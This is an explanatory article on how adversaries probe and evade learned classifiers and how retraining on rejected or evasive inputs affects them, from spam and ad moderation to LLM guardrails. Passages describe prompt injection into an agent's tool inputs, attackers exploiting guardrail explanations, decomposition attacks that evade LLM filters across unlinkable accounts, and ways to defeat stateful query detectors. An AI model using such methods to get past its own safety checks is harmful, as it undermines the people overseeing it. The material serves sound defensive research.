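# Adaptive evasion of learned classifiers and the effect of retraining on rejected inputs

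## What is a learned classifier, and what happens when its inputs respond to it?

A learned classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into categories, using a rule learned from examples whose categories are already known. Companies use such models to screen email for spam, software for malicious code and advertisements for banned products. More recently, companies have begun using them to screen the inputs and outputs of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. A classifier used for screening usually either accepts an input or rejects it.

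In most textbook uses of machine learning, inputs do not change in response to the model's output. A photograph of a cat stays the same when a model misclassifies it as a dog. But when a classifier filters advertisements, an author (anyone who submits content, honest or not) can revise a rejected advertisement and send it again. Some authors fix whatever broke the rules. An adaptive adversary keeps the violating content and changes its presentation until the filter accepts it. The operator, meanwhile, accumulates rejected inputs and can add them to the training examples and fit the classifier again, which is called retraining. Retraining on these inputs can help, do nothing or do harm, depending on the details.

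### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A filter for prohibited advertisements is an example of a learned classifier. Its builders collect past ads, label each one as permitted or violating, and fit a model that gives any new ad a score, which rises with the estimated chance of a violation. The operator then picks a threshold, and the filter rejects ads that score above it and accepts the rest. The filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a permitted ad that it rejects, and a miss is a violating ad that it accepts. The false positive rate is the share of permitted ads that the filter rejects.

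Suppose, for example, that a million ads arrive and 20,000 of them violate the policy. At one threshold, the filter catches 18,000 of the violating ads and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also rejects 9,800 of the 980,000 permitted ads. More than a third of its 27,800 rejections are then mistakes. If the operator raises the threshold until the false positive rate drops to 0.2%, wrongful rejections fall to 1,960, but the filter might now miss 5,000 violating ads instead of 2,000. A training set that treats rejection as equivalent to violation therefore contains errors from the start.

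The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave a spam filter 1 point for every correct decision and deducted 1 point for every spam message it let through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for every legitimate email it rejected. With a penalty of 10, the filter should reject a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the required odds are about 500 to 1. On a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 reduced the number of legitimate emails rejected from two to one and increased the number of spam messages let through from 94 to 165.

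Misses are also much harder to count than rejections. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives a total of more than 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed during the year, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. That percentage covers only the ads that Google eventually caught. The accompanying post, *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, gives the figure as over 99% of all policy-violating ads, a stronger claim that would require counting the violating ads nobody ever noticed. Violating inputs that a classifier accepts are its evasive examples, and an operator knows only about the ones that are later discovered.

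### The submission loop

Google's advertising system is a convenient example of the loop because the company documents most of the steps. Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* that Google reviews every submitted ad before the public can see it, and that traditional review systems rely on supervised models and human labels. The model scores the ad, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. By the end of 2025, the review was instant for most newly created Responsive Search Ads, a text format.

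According to Google's help page *Fix a disapproved ad or appeal a policy decision*, an advertiser whose ad is rejected sees a "Disapproved" status in the account and a link to the policy at issue. The advertiser can edit the ad and press "Save" to resubmit it for another automatic review. An advertiser who thinks the decision was wrong can instead appeal up to three times per ad before having to contact customer support. The successive versions of one ad, each revised after a rejection, form a resubmission chain. At some point the operator retrains the classifier on newly labelled examples, which changes the decision rule applied to the next submission.

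Google's *Circumventing systems* policy forbids advertisers to create variations of ads it has already disapproved in order to bypass detection, and Google suspends accounts that do so without prior warning. Under a milder rule, *Evasive ad content*, which covers manipulating text, images, videos or domains to get past enforcement, Google gives at least seven days' warning before a suspension. Honest advertisers and evaders both edit rejected ads and resubmit them, so the operator has to infer whether an edit removed the violation or only the signs by which the classifier had recognised it.

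Even revision intended to make content follow the rules can end up fitted to the classifier. Online advertising platforms reject millions of ads a day, according to *R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a language model that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, trained to reword rejected video ads for advertisers so that they comply. During training, the model received a reward of 1 when the platform's live violation detector passed its rewrite and 0 when it did not. Adding this reward alone to an already fine-tuned model raised the share of compliant rewrites from 82.6% to 89.9%, but it also raised the average number of altered sentences from 7.7 to 11.3. Further rewards for restraint and coherence, phased in after a first stage of training on compliance, brought the alterations back down to 7.5, with 85.5% compliance. Because a rewrite that breaks the rules undetected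 earns the same compliance reward as one that follows them, any blind spot in the detector can shape the ads that are resubmitted to it.

### Why the usual assumption fails

Machine learning normally assumes that training data and deployment data are independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, if a filter misses 5% of violating ads in a sample set aside for testing, its builders can expect it to miss about 5% in use. That expectation is no longer justified once authors respond to the classifier. If D is the distribution of inputs before anyone deploys the classifier f, and D(f) is the distribution once authors have begun to respond to it, then a test on data from D does not measure the errors that the operator faces on D(f). Collecting data from D(f) and fitting a new classifier g does not solve the problem by itself, because g will receive inputs from D(g), which nobody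 has sampled yet.

Adaptive evasion differs from ordinary drift, in which the data change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. New products appear, seasons change, and policies are revised (Google made 35 policy updates in 2025, any of which could change the correct label of an unchanged ad). Methods for handling drift let the process that generates the data vary over time but, as Dalvi and colleagues pointed out, not as a function of the classifier. An operator can hope to keep up with drift by retraining often enough, but when an adversary adapts to the classifier, each retraining helps cause the next change in the data.

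Evasion and poisoning are both deliberate, and the standard way to distinguish them is by timing. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates a model's training stage from its deployment stage. In evasion, the adversary modifies inputs to a trained model to change its predictions. In data poisoning, the adversary adds or alters some of the model's training examples. A spammer who rewords a message to get it delivered is evading the filter, but the same spammer is poisoning it if they send messages to corrupt its next training run.

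The two stages are easy to separate when training happens once. When a filter learns from its own traffic, a message submitted today may become a training example next month, so a message meant only to evade the current model can also affect what the next one learns.

### Spam filtering as a game

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of attacks on machine learning, dates the field's first work to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. By then, spammers had learned to defeat word-based filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones. The paper contributed a formal statement of the problem as a game between two players with costs and payoffs.

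In the game, legitimate messages come from a fixed distribution that the adversary cannot change. Spam comes from another distribution, and the adversary may turn any spam message x into A(x). Every change has a cost, and every spam message that the filter accepts brings a payoff. The adversary chooses A to maximise the average payoff minus the average cost of the changes. The cost term keeps the model realistic, since a spammer gains nothing from a message edited so much that it no longer sells the product. The filter maximises its expected payoff over the four possible outcomes, minus the cost of measuring the features it uses.

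The filter in the paper is naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up evidence word by word. Each word contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail, and the filter rejects a message whose total exceeds the threshold. The adversary therefore has a definite amount of evidence to cancel. It looks for the set of changes that does so with the least loss to itself, and makes them if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting the message through. Otherwise, it sends the message unchanged.

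To account for this, a filter has to revise only one quantity, the probability of seeing a message x′ if the sender is a spammer. The new value is the sum of the old probabilities of every original message x that the spammer would turn into x′. An innocent-looking message therefore becomes suspect when it is the easiest disguise for a lot of likely spam.

In the experiments, an adversary that could add up to 20 words per message raised the number of spam messages that ordinary naive Bayes missed from 94 of 481 to all 481. The filter designed to anticipate the adversary missed 93 and rejected no legitimate mail. When the adversary could only swap words for synonyms, ordinary naive Bayes missed 408 and the other filter missed 164. Ordinary drift did much less harm. Dalvi and colleagues imitated it by training both filters on this collection, which came from a linguistics mailing list, and testing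 them on a different set of emails. Both did only marginally worse than when trained on the second set directly.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs and payoffs, the adversary also knows the filter's model and believes the filter is naive, and nobody has tampered with the training data, which rules out poisoning. The anticipating filter also depends on its opponent playing as predicted. Taken literally, its formula gives zero probability to an obvious spam message that the spammer could easily have disguised but didn't, so the filter would accept that message even where it would catch a disguised version.

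Most of the paper's analysis allows each player a single move. The paper found that computing an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, was intractable in general, so it used simulation to study the repeated game. After each round, a new naive Bayes model was trained on the modified messages, with the current filter's verdicts as labels, and both players used that model in the next round. The innocent words that the adversary added in one round appeared in so much spam that the retrained model stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The adversary then dropped those words, and they became signs of legitimate mail again. As a result, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

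### Four meanings of "retraining on rejected inputs"

That simulation is one version of retraining on rejected inputs. The phrase can describe at least four procedures, which differ in where the examples come from and who labels them.

In self-labelling, the classifier's decision becomes the label, so every rejected ad enters the training set as a violation, including the 9,800 permitted ones in the invented example above. Self-labelling takes little effort, so large systems have reasons to rely on it. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a related practice at Google. Out of 400 million ad images, an LLM reviewed about 400,000, and the system copied the resulting labels to similar images. The system then used both the direct and the copied labels to help select which images the LLM would review next, though the article does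 not describe retraining the LLM on its own labels.

People can label the rejections instead, through routine review or appeals. This corrects false positives but takes reviewers' time, and Qiao and colleagues cite limited human review capacity as a reason for turning to LLMs. Appeals take less effort to collect but cover only advertisers who object. Even careful reviewers will miss the violating ads that the filter accepted, because those ads aren't among the rejections.

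Those ads enter the training data only if someone discovers them later. User reports are one source of such examples, and Google acted on more than four times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. These reports show where the classifier is wrong, but only after the harm has begun and only where somebody noticed. Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive: the adversary devises an attack, and the designer studies it and then adds features or retrains.

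In their proactive alternative, the defender simulates the adversary before deployment, generates evasive examples and trains on them. The defender knows the correct labels, provided the modified inputs still do what the originals did, and no user has to be harmed first. But the examples cover only the attacks the defender thought to simulate.

Strictly speaking, only the self-labelled and human-labelled examples are rejected inputs, because an evasive example is by definition one that the classifier accepted. People conflate the four procedures because a single resubmission chain can contain several rejections and end in an evasion. The effect of retraining differs among them, so a result about one does not apply to the others without further argument.

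## How much does an adversary learn from each rejection?

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game knows the filter's model from the start. Most real adversaries don't, and must submit inputs to learn what a filter rejects. How fast they learn depends partly on what the operator sends back with each rejection.

### Decisions, scores and explanations

An accept-or-reject decision carries at most one bit of information, and less when the adversary can predict it. If a message has a 99% chance of rejection, the decision provides about 0.08 bits on average. A score reported to three decimal places has about a thousand possible values and can carry up to ten bits. It also shows whether an edit moved a rejected message closer to acceptance, which a second rejection without a score does not.

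Suppose a filter scores each message by adding up weights for the words it contains, from a list of 1,000. An adversary who sees the total can learn a word's weight by adding the word to a message and comparing the two totals. Learning all the weights this way takes 1,001 submissions, including the original message. If the adversary sees only the filter's decisions, most of these edits reveal little, because adding a single word rarely moves the total across the threshold.

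Even a short explanation can save an adversary a lot of searching. If one word out of 1,000 caused a rejection, an adversary who removes half of the remaining suspect words at a time needs about ten decisions from the classifier to find it. If the rejection message names the word, the adversary needs none of them. Google's link to the policy at issue is less specific, but the author still learns which rule to look at.

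Withholding scores and explanations slows a determined adversary but may not stop them. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues note in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) that attacks using only an image classifier's final label can, given enough queries, match attacks with full knowledge of the model. The number of queries needed depends on the classifier and on what the adversary is willing to change.

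### Searching for a cheap accepted input

If a filter uses a single numerical feature, an adversary can closely estimate its threshold from a few decisions. Suppose the filter rejects any input whose feature exceeds a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. The adversary submits an input at 0.5, and the decision reveals which half of the range contains the threshold. The adversary then submits an input at the middle of that half, and each further decision halves the interval again. After k decisions, the interval has length 1/2^k, so ten decisions locate the threshold to within 1/1024 of the range, and 20 to within about a millionth.

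Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied evasion of classifiers with many features. Their adversary has an ideal message that the filter rejects, one message that it accepts, and a cost function that measures how much worse any other message is for the adversary's purpose. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. The adversary succeeds if it finds an accepted message whose cost is within a fixed factor of that minimum, with a number of queries that grows at most polynomially in the number of features and the size of the classifier's description. This definition does not require the adversary to learn the whole classifier.

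Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear classifiers, which reject an input x when its score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, exceeds a threshold T. The adversary tries to minimize the total weighted change to x, where changing feature i by one unit adds aᵢ to the total. If features are continuous, it can do this by changing only the feature with the largest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ, which lowers the score most for each unit added to the total. The adversary can estimate each relative weight with a search like the one above, then change the best feature until the classifier accepts the input. Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum total for any positive ε the adversary chooses.

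Boolean features, such as whether a word appears in an email, are harder to learn about because the adversary can't change them gradually. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method always solves it in polynomial time. But if every change counts equally, the adversary can still evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from the accepted message and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal one. It then repeatedly tries to drop a change or replace two changes with one, keeping whatever the filter accepts.

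When none of these steps works any more, the message has at most twice as many changes as it needs to get past the filter. If an accepted version had fewer than half as many changes, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, and the search would already have replaced those two with it. The adversary can find this message while learning only part of how the filter works.

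Lowd and Meek tested a more efficient version of this search on two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum-entropy model, which is another kind of linear classifier. Both were trained on 500,000 messages from Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the adversary was mostly limited to manipulating words from either a 23,000-word dictionary or one of two 1,000-word lists. In 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against the maximum-entropy model, the search never found a first word that changed the decision. In the remaining runs, the median disguise required at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst required 50% more.

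The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000, for the maximum-entropy filter and a list of 1,000 random words, to 261,000, for naive Bayes and the full dictionary. These figures overstate what a knowledgeable spammer would need, since Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected domain knowledge to reduce the count considerably. Someone with a test account and an automatic mailer could send this many queries, but it is far too many for someone who edits advertisements by hand.

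*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose accepted or rejected region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions of a linear classifier are convex, and an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a set distance of normal behaviour has a convex accepted region.

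Suppose the rejected region is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of changes to D features. The inputs that cost at most C then form a diamond-shaped body with 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the filter rejects every corner, it also rejects everything inside, because the region is convex, so the minimal cost is at least C. If it accepts a corner, the minimal cost is at most C. Each round of queries therefore tightens one of the bounds, and the next round sets C to the geometric mean of the two. Starting from bounds of 1 and 1,024, seven rounds bring the adversary within 10% of the minimum. With 20 features, this takes at most 7 × 40 = 280 queries.

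The adversary may need far more queries if its cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal input. For a convex rejected region, Nelson and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs at least α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where α = (1+ε)²/((1+ε)²−1). With the same 20 features and 10% tolerance, that is about seven million queries. The difficulty of evasion therefore depends on how the adversary's cost is measured as well as on the filter. When the accepted region is convex, a randomised search is efficient under both kinds of cost. None of their algorithms reconstructs the boundary, a task that can take exponentially many queries for convex regions in general.

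### Why text is different

These searches assume that the adversary can submit any combination of feature values, but an adversary writing text can submit only actual text, and there is no midpoint between two sentences. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that it is generally difficult to work backwards from feature values to a real email. The problem is worse with a modern language model, which turns a sentence into thousands of internal numbers, because rewording one phrase can shift many of them at once.

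The cost function is also no longer a simple sum over edits, because replacing a word may leave a sales pitch intact or ruin it, depending on the words around it. There is also little reason to expect convex regions, since two sentences that are acceptable separately can make a prohibited claim together.

The query counts above therefore don't carry over to written content. This is of limited help to defenders, because an adversary needs only one accepted version and can find one by repeated rewriting, without knowing where the boundary lies. Accept-or-reject decisions alone can also guide what the adversary tries next. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied adversaries who split a harmful task into requests that each look permissible, send them to an LLM service from accounts that the service cannot link, and combine the answers.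 An adversary with a fixed strategy succeeded in 47.2% of cases, while one that used the service's allow-or-block decisions to favour approaches that had worked before succeeded in 99.4%.

This setting favors the adversary because no single request contains anything a filter should reject, whereas a prohibited advertisement contains a violation that a reviewer can find. The comparison between the two adversaries is still informative, because the second had only the decisions as extra information.

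### When the adversary reads the explanation

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured what an adversary learns from the explanation given with a rejection. The study looked at LLM agents, which are language models that carry out tasks for a user through software tools such as a banking system. A guardrail, a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an LLM system, checks each action before it takes effect. When the guardrail rejects an action, it sends a message back to the agent, and in this study the adversary reads that message too. The adversary can also alter the text that the agent receives from the user or from its tools.

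In one example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, and an adversary has added an instruction to send the money to a new account. If the agent receives only a fixed message that the request can't go through, it gives up, and the user's rent payment stays wrong. An explanation that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records lets the adversary meet that condition by forging a second record. A message that identifies the rent payment and states that the user asked to change only its amount lets the agent correct the action without revealing a condition the adversary could meet with a false claim.

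Man and colleagues first tried to get such messages by instruction alone, telling the guardrail model not to reveal how it detected problems or suggest fixes that an attacker could make merely by asserting something. They then co-evolved the guardrail with an attacker, alternating between the two for four rounds of updates each. Each update revised a written library of lessons and left the model's weights unchanged. The lessons came from 65 pairs of harmful and legitimate tasks set in the same environments. The attacker learned only from what a real attacker could see, while the guardrail learned from the full record.

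The table shows results for one pair of models on 474 scenarios that Man and colleagues held out of training. An attack counts as successful if it achieved its harmful objective in at least one of five attempts.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
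| Unlearned explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| After co-evolution | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Unlearned explanations raised attack success by nine percentage points, or about 43 scenarios, and helped legitimate users by only about one point. Co-evolution removed almost all of the added risk and restored about two thirds of the legitimate work lost to the fixed message under attack. In a second benchmark, where the attacker never reads the messages, unlearned explanations raised attack success only from 1.2% to 2.7%. This supports the idea that most of the damage came from the attacker reading the explanations, though the small rise suggests that explanations can also mislead the agent when the attacker doesn't read them.

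Man and colleagues also tried hiding the guardrail's messages from the attacker during co-evolution. Attack success in the final test was then 39.5%, no better than with unlearned explanations. The guardrail seems to have needed an attacker that exploited its messages to learn safer ones. They also tested the learned decisions and the learned messages separately, with a stronger model as the guardrail. With the learned decisions and a fixed message, attack success was about 22.6% and legitimate completion was 60.1%. Adding the learned messages raised completion to 86.1% and barely changed attack success, which was 22.1%.

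Man and colleagues ran a cross-play test, in which every saved version of the attacker faced every saved version of the guardrail. Average attack success fell from 51.0% against the initial guardrail to 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. Two more updates brought no further improvement, and the average stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each new attacker did slightly better than its predecessor against the current guardrail, by 1.6 to 4.7 points. One task pair is worth about 1.5 points in this test, so the smaller attacker gains could be noise, while the plateau in the guardrail's performance is clearer.

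The cross-play test used the same 65 pairs that the guardrail had trained on, so it shows how training progressed but can't predict performance on new tasks. Each trained version in the study also comes from a single training run, and another run might have scored several points higher or lower. With 474 scenarios, the difference between 30.3% and 31.1% is about four scenarios, too few to tell the two guardrails apart.

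A more basic limit is that the guardrail in these scenarios has a protected copy of the user's original request, so it can describe what the user wanted without helping the attacker. An advertising platform has no such record, and the person who reads the rejection also wrote the ad and may or may not be honest. Man and colleagues also tested 203 scenarios in which the user is the attacker, and the learned guardrail reduced attack success there as well. But every request in those scenarios was harmful, so they don't test whether a message can help honest authors without helping dishonest ones.

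### Ways of revealing less

Operators have several ways to give adversaries less to learn from, and honest authors pay something for each.

A fixed rejection message is the simplest way to limit what an adversary learns. The best evidence for it here is the nine-point difference between fixed messages and unlearned explanations. However, the adversary can still see whether the action took effect or the ad appeared, which is all the searches described above need. Fixed messages also hindered honest users in the rent scenario. The agent never completed the legitimate update in five attempts with a fixed message, but did so in four out of five with the co-evolved guardrail.

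One intermediate option is to name the policy at issue but not the phrase that triggered the rejection. Even a cautious message can leak information over time. According to one lesson in the co-evolved library, the guardrail should say only that the destination a user supplied is not on a confidential list, and never confirm or deny other candidates, because enough denials would reveal the list.

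Delaying decisions slows each round of learning. If every decision took a day, the ten-step search for a threshold would take ten days. But an adversary with many accounts can submit several versions at once. In the 280-query example, the 40 queries in a round don't depend on one another, so the adversary waits seven days instead of 280. Honest authors usually have one ad to fix, so they can't speed things up this way and would wait a day after every correction. Google has instead moved to instant review.

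Rate limits restrict the number of submissions instead. The shortest of Lowd and Meek's median searches took about 9,000 queries, which would take almost two and a half years at a limit of ten a day per account. An adversary with 100 accounts would finish in nine days, so the protection depends largely on how hard it is to open more accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites a defence against model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model using its answers, that forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. That is a real obstacle where accounts require a verified business or a payment card, but a minor one where they are free.

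Limiting retries helps even less when attackers need few of them. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, allowing them to block at most 1% of legitimate requests that resemble parts of an attack and at most 0.5% of ordinary traffic. On kinds of task the defences had not seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. A strict limit would also most affect agencies and large advertisers, who have many ads to correct.

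Randomising a filter's decisions makes each answer less reliable. Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against a noisy classifier, but noise gives little protection against a simple search. Suppose a filter reverses 10% of its decisions at random. An adversary who submits each test input five times and takes the majority answer will misread fewer than 1% of the inputs, so the ten-decision search becomes a 50-decision search. The adversary may not need to search, since a violating ad that has a 10% chance of acceptance each time will more likely than not get through within seven attempts, even if it is never changed.

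The filter could give the same answer to identical copies, but the adversary would then have to vary the copies only slightly. In a theoretical analysis, Sun and colleagues found that if the defender may block only a small fixed share of legitimate requests, attack success approaches 100% as retries increase, however the defender randomises.

In the earlier example of a million ads, the same 10% reversal would make the filter reject about 97,000 permitted ads that it would otherwise have accepted, and accept 1,800 violating ads that it would otherwise have caught. Confining the randomness to scores near the threshold would reduce both numbers, but most of the wrongful rejections would then fall on honest advertisers whose ads are borderline.

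The most studied approach is to detect the adversary's probing. Probing tends to involve many similar inputs, so the operator can store past submissions and compare each new one with them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed this for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, aiming to catch an attack before it succeeded. By design, their method can't detect an attack that someone prepares offline and submits once. It also tracked each account separately, so an adversary could spread the queries over several accounts to avoid detection. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a faster method that compares compact fingerprints of images and doesn't rely on account information. It reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%.

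Later attackers got past Blacklight by using its rejections as feedback too. They adjusted the size and direction of their changes until successive queries were just different enough to avoid a match. A defender can respond with misdirection, returning a false answer in place of a rejection. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a defence of this general kind that withstood the attack on Blacklight, but they also trained attackers that bypassed Blacklight without seeing any rejections. They concluded that systems need defences that control their responses, and that adaptive attackers will eventually get around any fixed defence. On an advertising platform, misdirection would mean telling advertisers that an ad is running when it isn't. An adversary could check by looking for the ad, while an honest advertiser whose ad the filter had misjudged might never learn there was anything to appeal.

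Similarity is also a poor sign of bad intent. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera, which look like an attack because they are nearly identical. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), methods that compare one query with another raise such false alarms and also miss attackers who stay just below the similarity threshold. On an advertising platform, a detector that penalised near-copies would also penalise honest authors for correcting rejected ads.

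Linking submissions by account rather than by resemblance avoids this difficulty only if identities are reliable. Sun and colleagues found that an ideal defender can stop attackers who don't retry, with few wrongful blocks, when legitimate requests come from established, recognisable groups of users and attacks come from new ones. If legitimate requests also come from new accounts that look the same as the attackers', the defender has to treat both alike. When attackers can retry, the defence fails even if legitimate users are recognisable, so Sun and colleagues recommend measures such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new identity. Either measure would also burden honest newcomers, who may need several attempts to get a first ad right.

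## What does retraining on evasive examples achieve in theory?

Each of the searches described above ends with a violating input that the classifier accepts. If the operator later discovers that input, the obvious response is to label it as a violation and train on it. But the adversary will respond to the retrained classifier too, so the benefit of retraining depends on what the adversary can do next. Theoretical work addresses how many violations a retrained classifier can still miss and whether repeated retraining eventually converges.

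### Adversarial risk

Training a classifier usually means choosing parameters θ that minimise a total loss over labelled examples. The loss l(θ, x) measures how wrong the classifier is about example x, and commonly used losses are never negative. Trainers often add a penalty for large parameters to reduce overfitting. Minimising this total assumes that each violating example's author would submit the same version whatever the classifier did.

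Adversarial risk replaces each violating example with the version its author would submit against the classifier in question. Let A(θ, x) be an attack model, a rule that predicts how the author of x would disguise it against a classifier with parameters θ. If no disguise is worth making, A(θ, x) is just x. The adversarial risk is then

R(θ) = Σ l(θ, x) over honest examples + Σ l(θ, A(θ, x)) over violating examples + penalty(θ).

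Suppose a filter gives every ad a score and rejects ads that score at or above a threshold. In the training data, honest ads score between 0 and 5 and all 20,000 violating ads score 8. The builders put the threshold in the middle of the gap, at 6.5, and the filter makes no errors. But if an adversary can lower an ad's score by up to 2 points without ruining the ad, it can resubmit all the violating ads at 6.4, and the filter will accept them. If each error adds 1 to the loss and we ignore the penalty, the ordinary training loss is 0 and the adversarial risk is 20,000.

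Adversarial risk is hard to minimise directly because the second sum changes with θ. To evaluate even one candidate classifier, the defender has to work out the adversary's best response for every violating example.

### The RAD algorithm

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, proposed an algorithm called RAD that avoids this problem by alternating between ordinary training and simulated attacks. It works with any learning algorithm and any attack model:

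1. Start with the labelled training data, and create an empty set N(x) for each violating example x.
2. Train a classifier on the original data together with everything in the sets N(x).
3. For each violating example x, use the attack model to find the disguise A(θ, x) against the classifier just trained.
4. If that disguise is not yet in the training data, add it to N(x), labelled as a violation.
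5. If step 4 added anything for any example, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and return the current classifier.

In the example above, RAD first trains a filter with a threshold of 6.5, and the attack model responds with disguises that score 6.4. With these in the training data, the gap between honest and violating ads runs from 5 to 6.4, so the new threshold is 5.7. The adversary can't get below 6, so one retraining ends evasion, and it does so without causing any wrongful rejections.

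### Why the training loss is an upper bound

Li and colleagues proved that when RAD stops, its training loss T(θ*) is at least as large as the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier of the same type could achieve. Here θ* denotes the parameters RAD returns, and T(θ*) is their loss on the final training data, including the penalty.

RAD stops only when every disguise the attack model produces against θ* is already in the training data. The total T(θ*) therefore includes the loss on A(θ*, x) for every violating x. It also includes the loss on every honest example and the penalty, so every term of the adversarial risk R(θ*) appears in T(θ*). The remaining terms are losses on original violating examples and older disguises, and these can't be negative. It follows that R(θ*) ≤ T(θ*). Since the minimum of R over all classifiers can't exceed its value at θ*,

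min R(θ) ≤ R(θ*) ≤ T(θ*).

The second inequality is more useful in practice because it concerns the classifier that the operator will deploy. If RAD finishes with a training loss of 300, and each miss adds at least 1 to the loss, then the modelled adversary can get at most 300 of the violating training examples past that classifier. This bound holds even if training doesn't find the exact minimum of the loss. Li and colleagues state their result for all parameter values, not just θ*, and that version does require exact training.

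### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee covers a real adversary only if none of its disguises would cause more loss than the ones the attack model produces. Suppose the defender in the example trains against an adversary who can lower scores by 2 points, but the real one can lower them by 4. RAD stops at a threshold of 5.7 with zero training loss, and the real adversary gets every violating ad through with a score of 5.6.

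Even if the defender knows what the adversary wants, finding the adversary's best disguise can be computationally hard. Li and colleagues therefore approximated it with a search that repeatedly picks a feature at random and changes it if that helps the adversary. The search can get stuck at a disguise that no single change improves, so they restarted it from several points. They then proved a weaker bound that allows for the search sometimes missing the best disguise. If it misses 1% of the time and there are 1,000 violating examples, the bound rises by about 19 errors at 95% confidence.

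An attack model can also be stronger than the real adversary. In an experiment analysed by Li and colleagues, people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter and were much less effective than the automated search. When Li and colleagues retrained a filter on a model of human behaviour, it also held up better against the participants' actual submissions. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only ten emails, and professional spammers may have more skill and patience than the participants.

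The guarantee also requires RAD to keep every example it adds at full weight, because the step from R(θ*) to T(θ*) relies on each current disguise counting as a full example in the training data. Li and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if the operator deletes old disguises or reduces their weight to restore the original balance between honest and violating examples.

Finally, RAD has to stop, which it does when a round adds no new disguises. This always happens eventually if the attack model can produce only finitely many disguises. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the runs that met this stopping condition took between 5 and 20 rounds. But RAD may never stop when scores are continuous. If the adversary can lower scores by 4 points and always submits just below the threshold, the midpoint rule moves the threshold from 6.5 to 5.75, then to 5.375, and so on towards 5. In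 every round, the training loss is zero but every violating ad still gets through.

Even when all three conditions hold, the bound covers only the ads in the training data. A classifier with enough parameters could learn every disguise it was trained on and still miss disguises of new ads. Only experiments can show whether retraining also protects against attacks outside the model, and researchers have studied this most closely in malware detectors.

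### When disguises look like honest content

An adversary who can lower scores by 4 points poses a harder problem, because disguised violations can score as low as some honest ads. To catch every violation, the filter has to reject everything that scores 4 or more. If honest scores are spread evenly between 0 and 5, this rejects a fifth of honest ads.

With 980,000 honest ads, that means wrongly rejecting 196,000 to stop 20,000 violations. This is worth doing only if a miss does more than 9.8 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. A threshold of 4.5 would reject 98,000 honest ads and stop no violations, because the adversary would submit everything at 4.4. The sensible options are to reject a fifth of honest ads or to leave the threshold at 5 or above and accept the misses.

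RAD can choose badly between these options. Suppose a miss and a wrongful rejection count equally, and the attack model always makes the smallest sufficient change, in steps of 0.1. After a few rounds, the threshold reaches 5 and the disguised ads score 4.9. Lowering the threshold to 4.9 would reject 19,600 honest ads, which is slightly better than missing 20,000 violating ones, so the next classifier uses 4.9 and the adversary moves to 4.8.

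The training data now contain two versions of every violating ad with scores below 5, and the trainer counts both. A threshold of 4.8 causes 39,200 errors on these data, compared with 40,000 for a threshold of 5, so the threshold drops again. It keeps dropping for the same reason until RAD stops at a threshold of 4, with 196,000 wrongful rejections. A threshold of 5 would have caused only 20,000 errors. The bound is correct, since 196,000 is more than 20,000, but the bound and the adversarial risk of the classifier RAD returned are both almost ten times too high.

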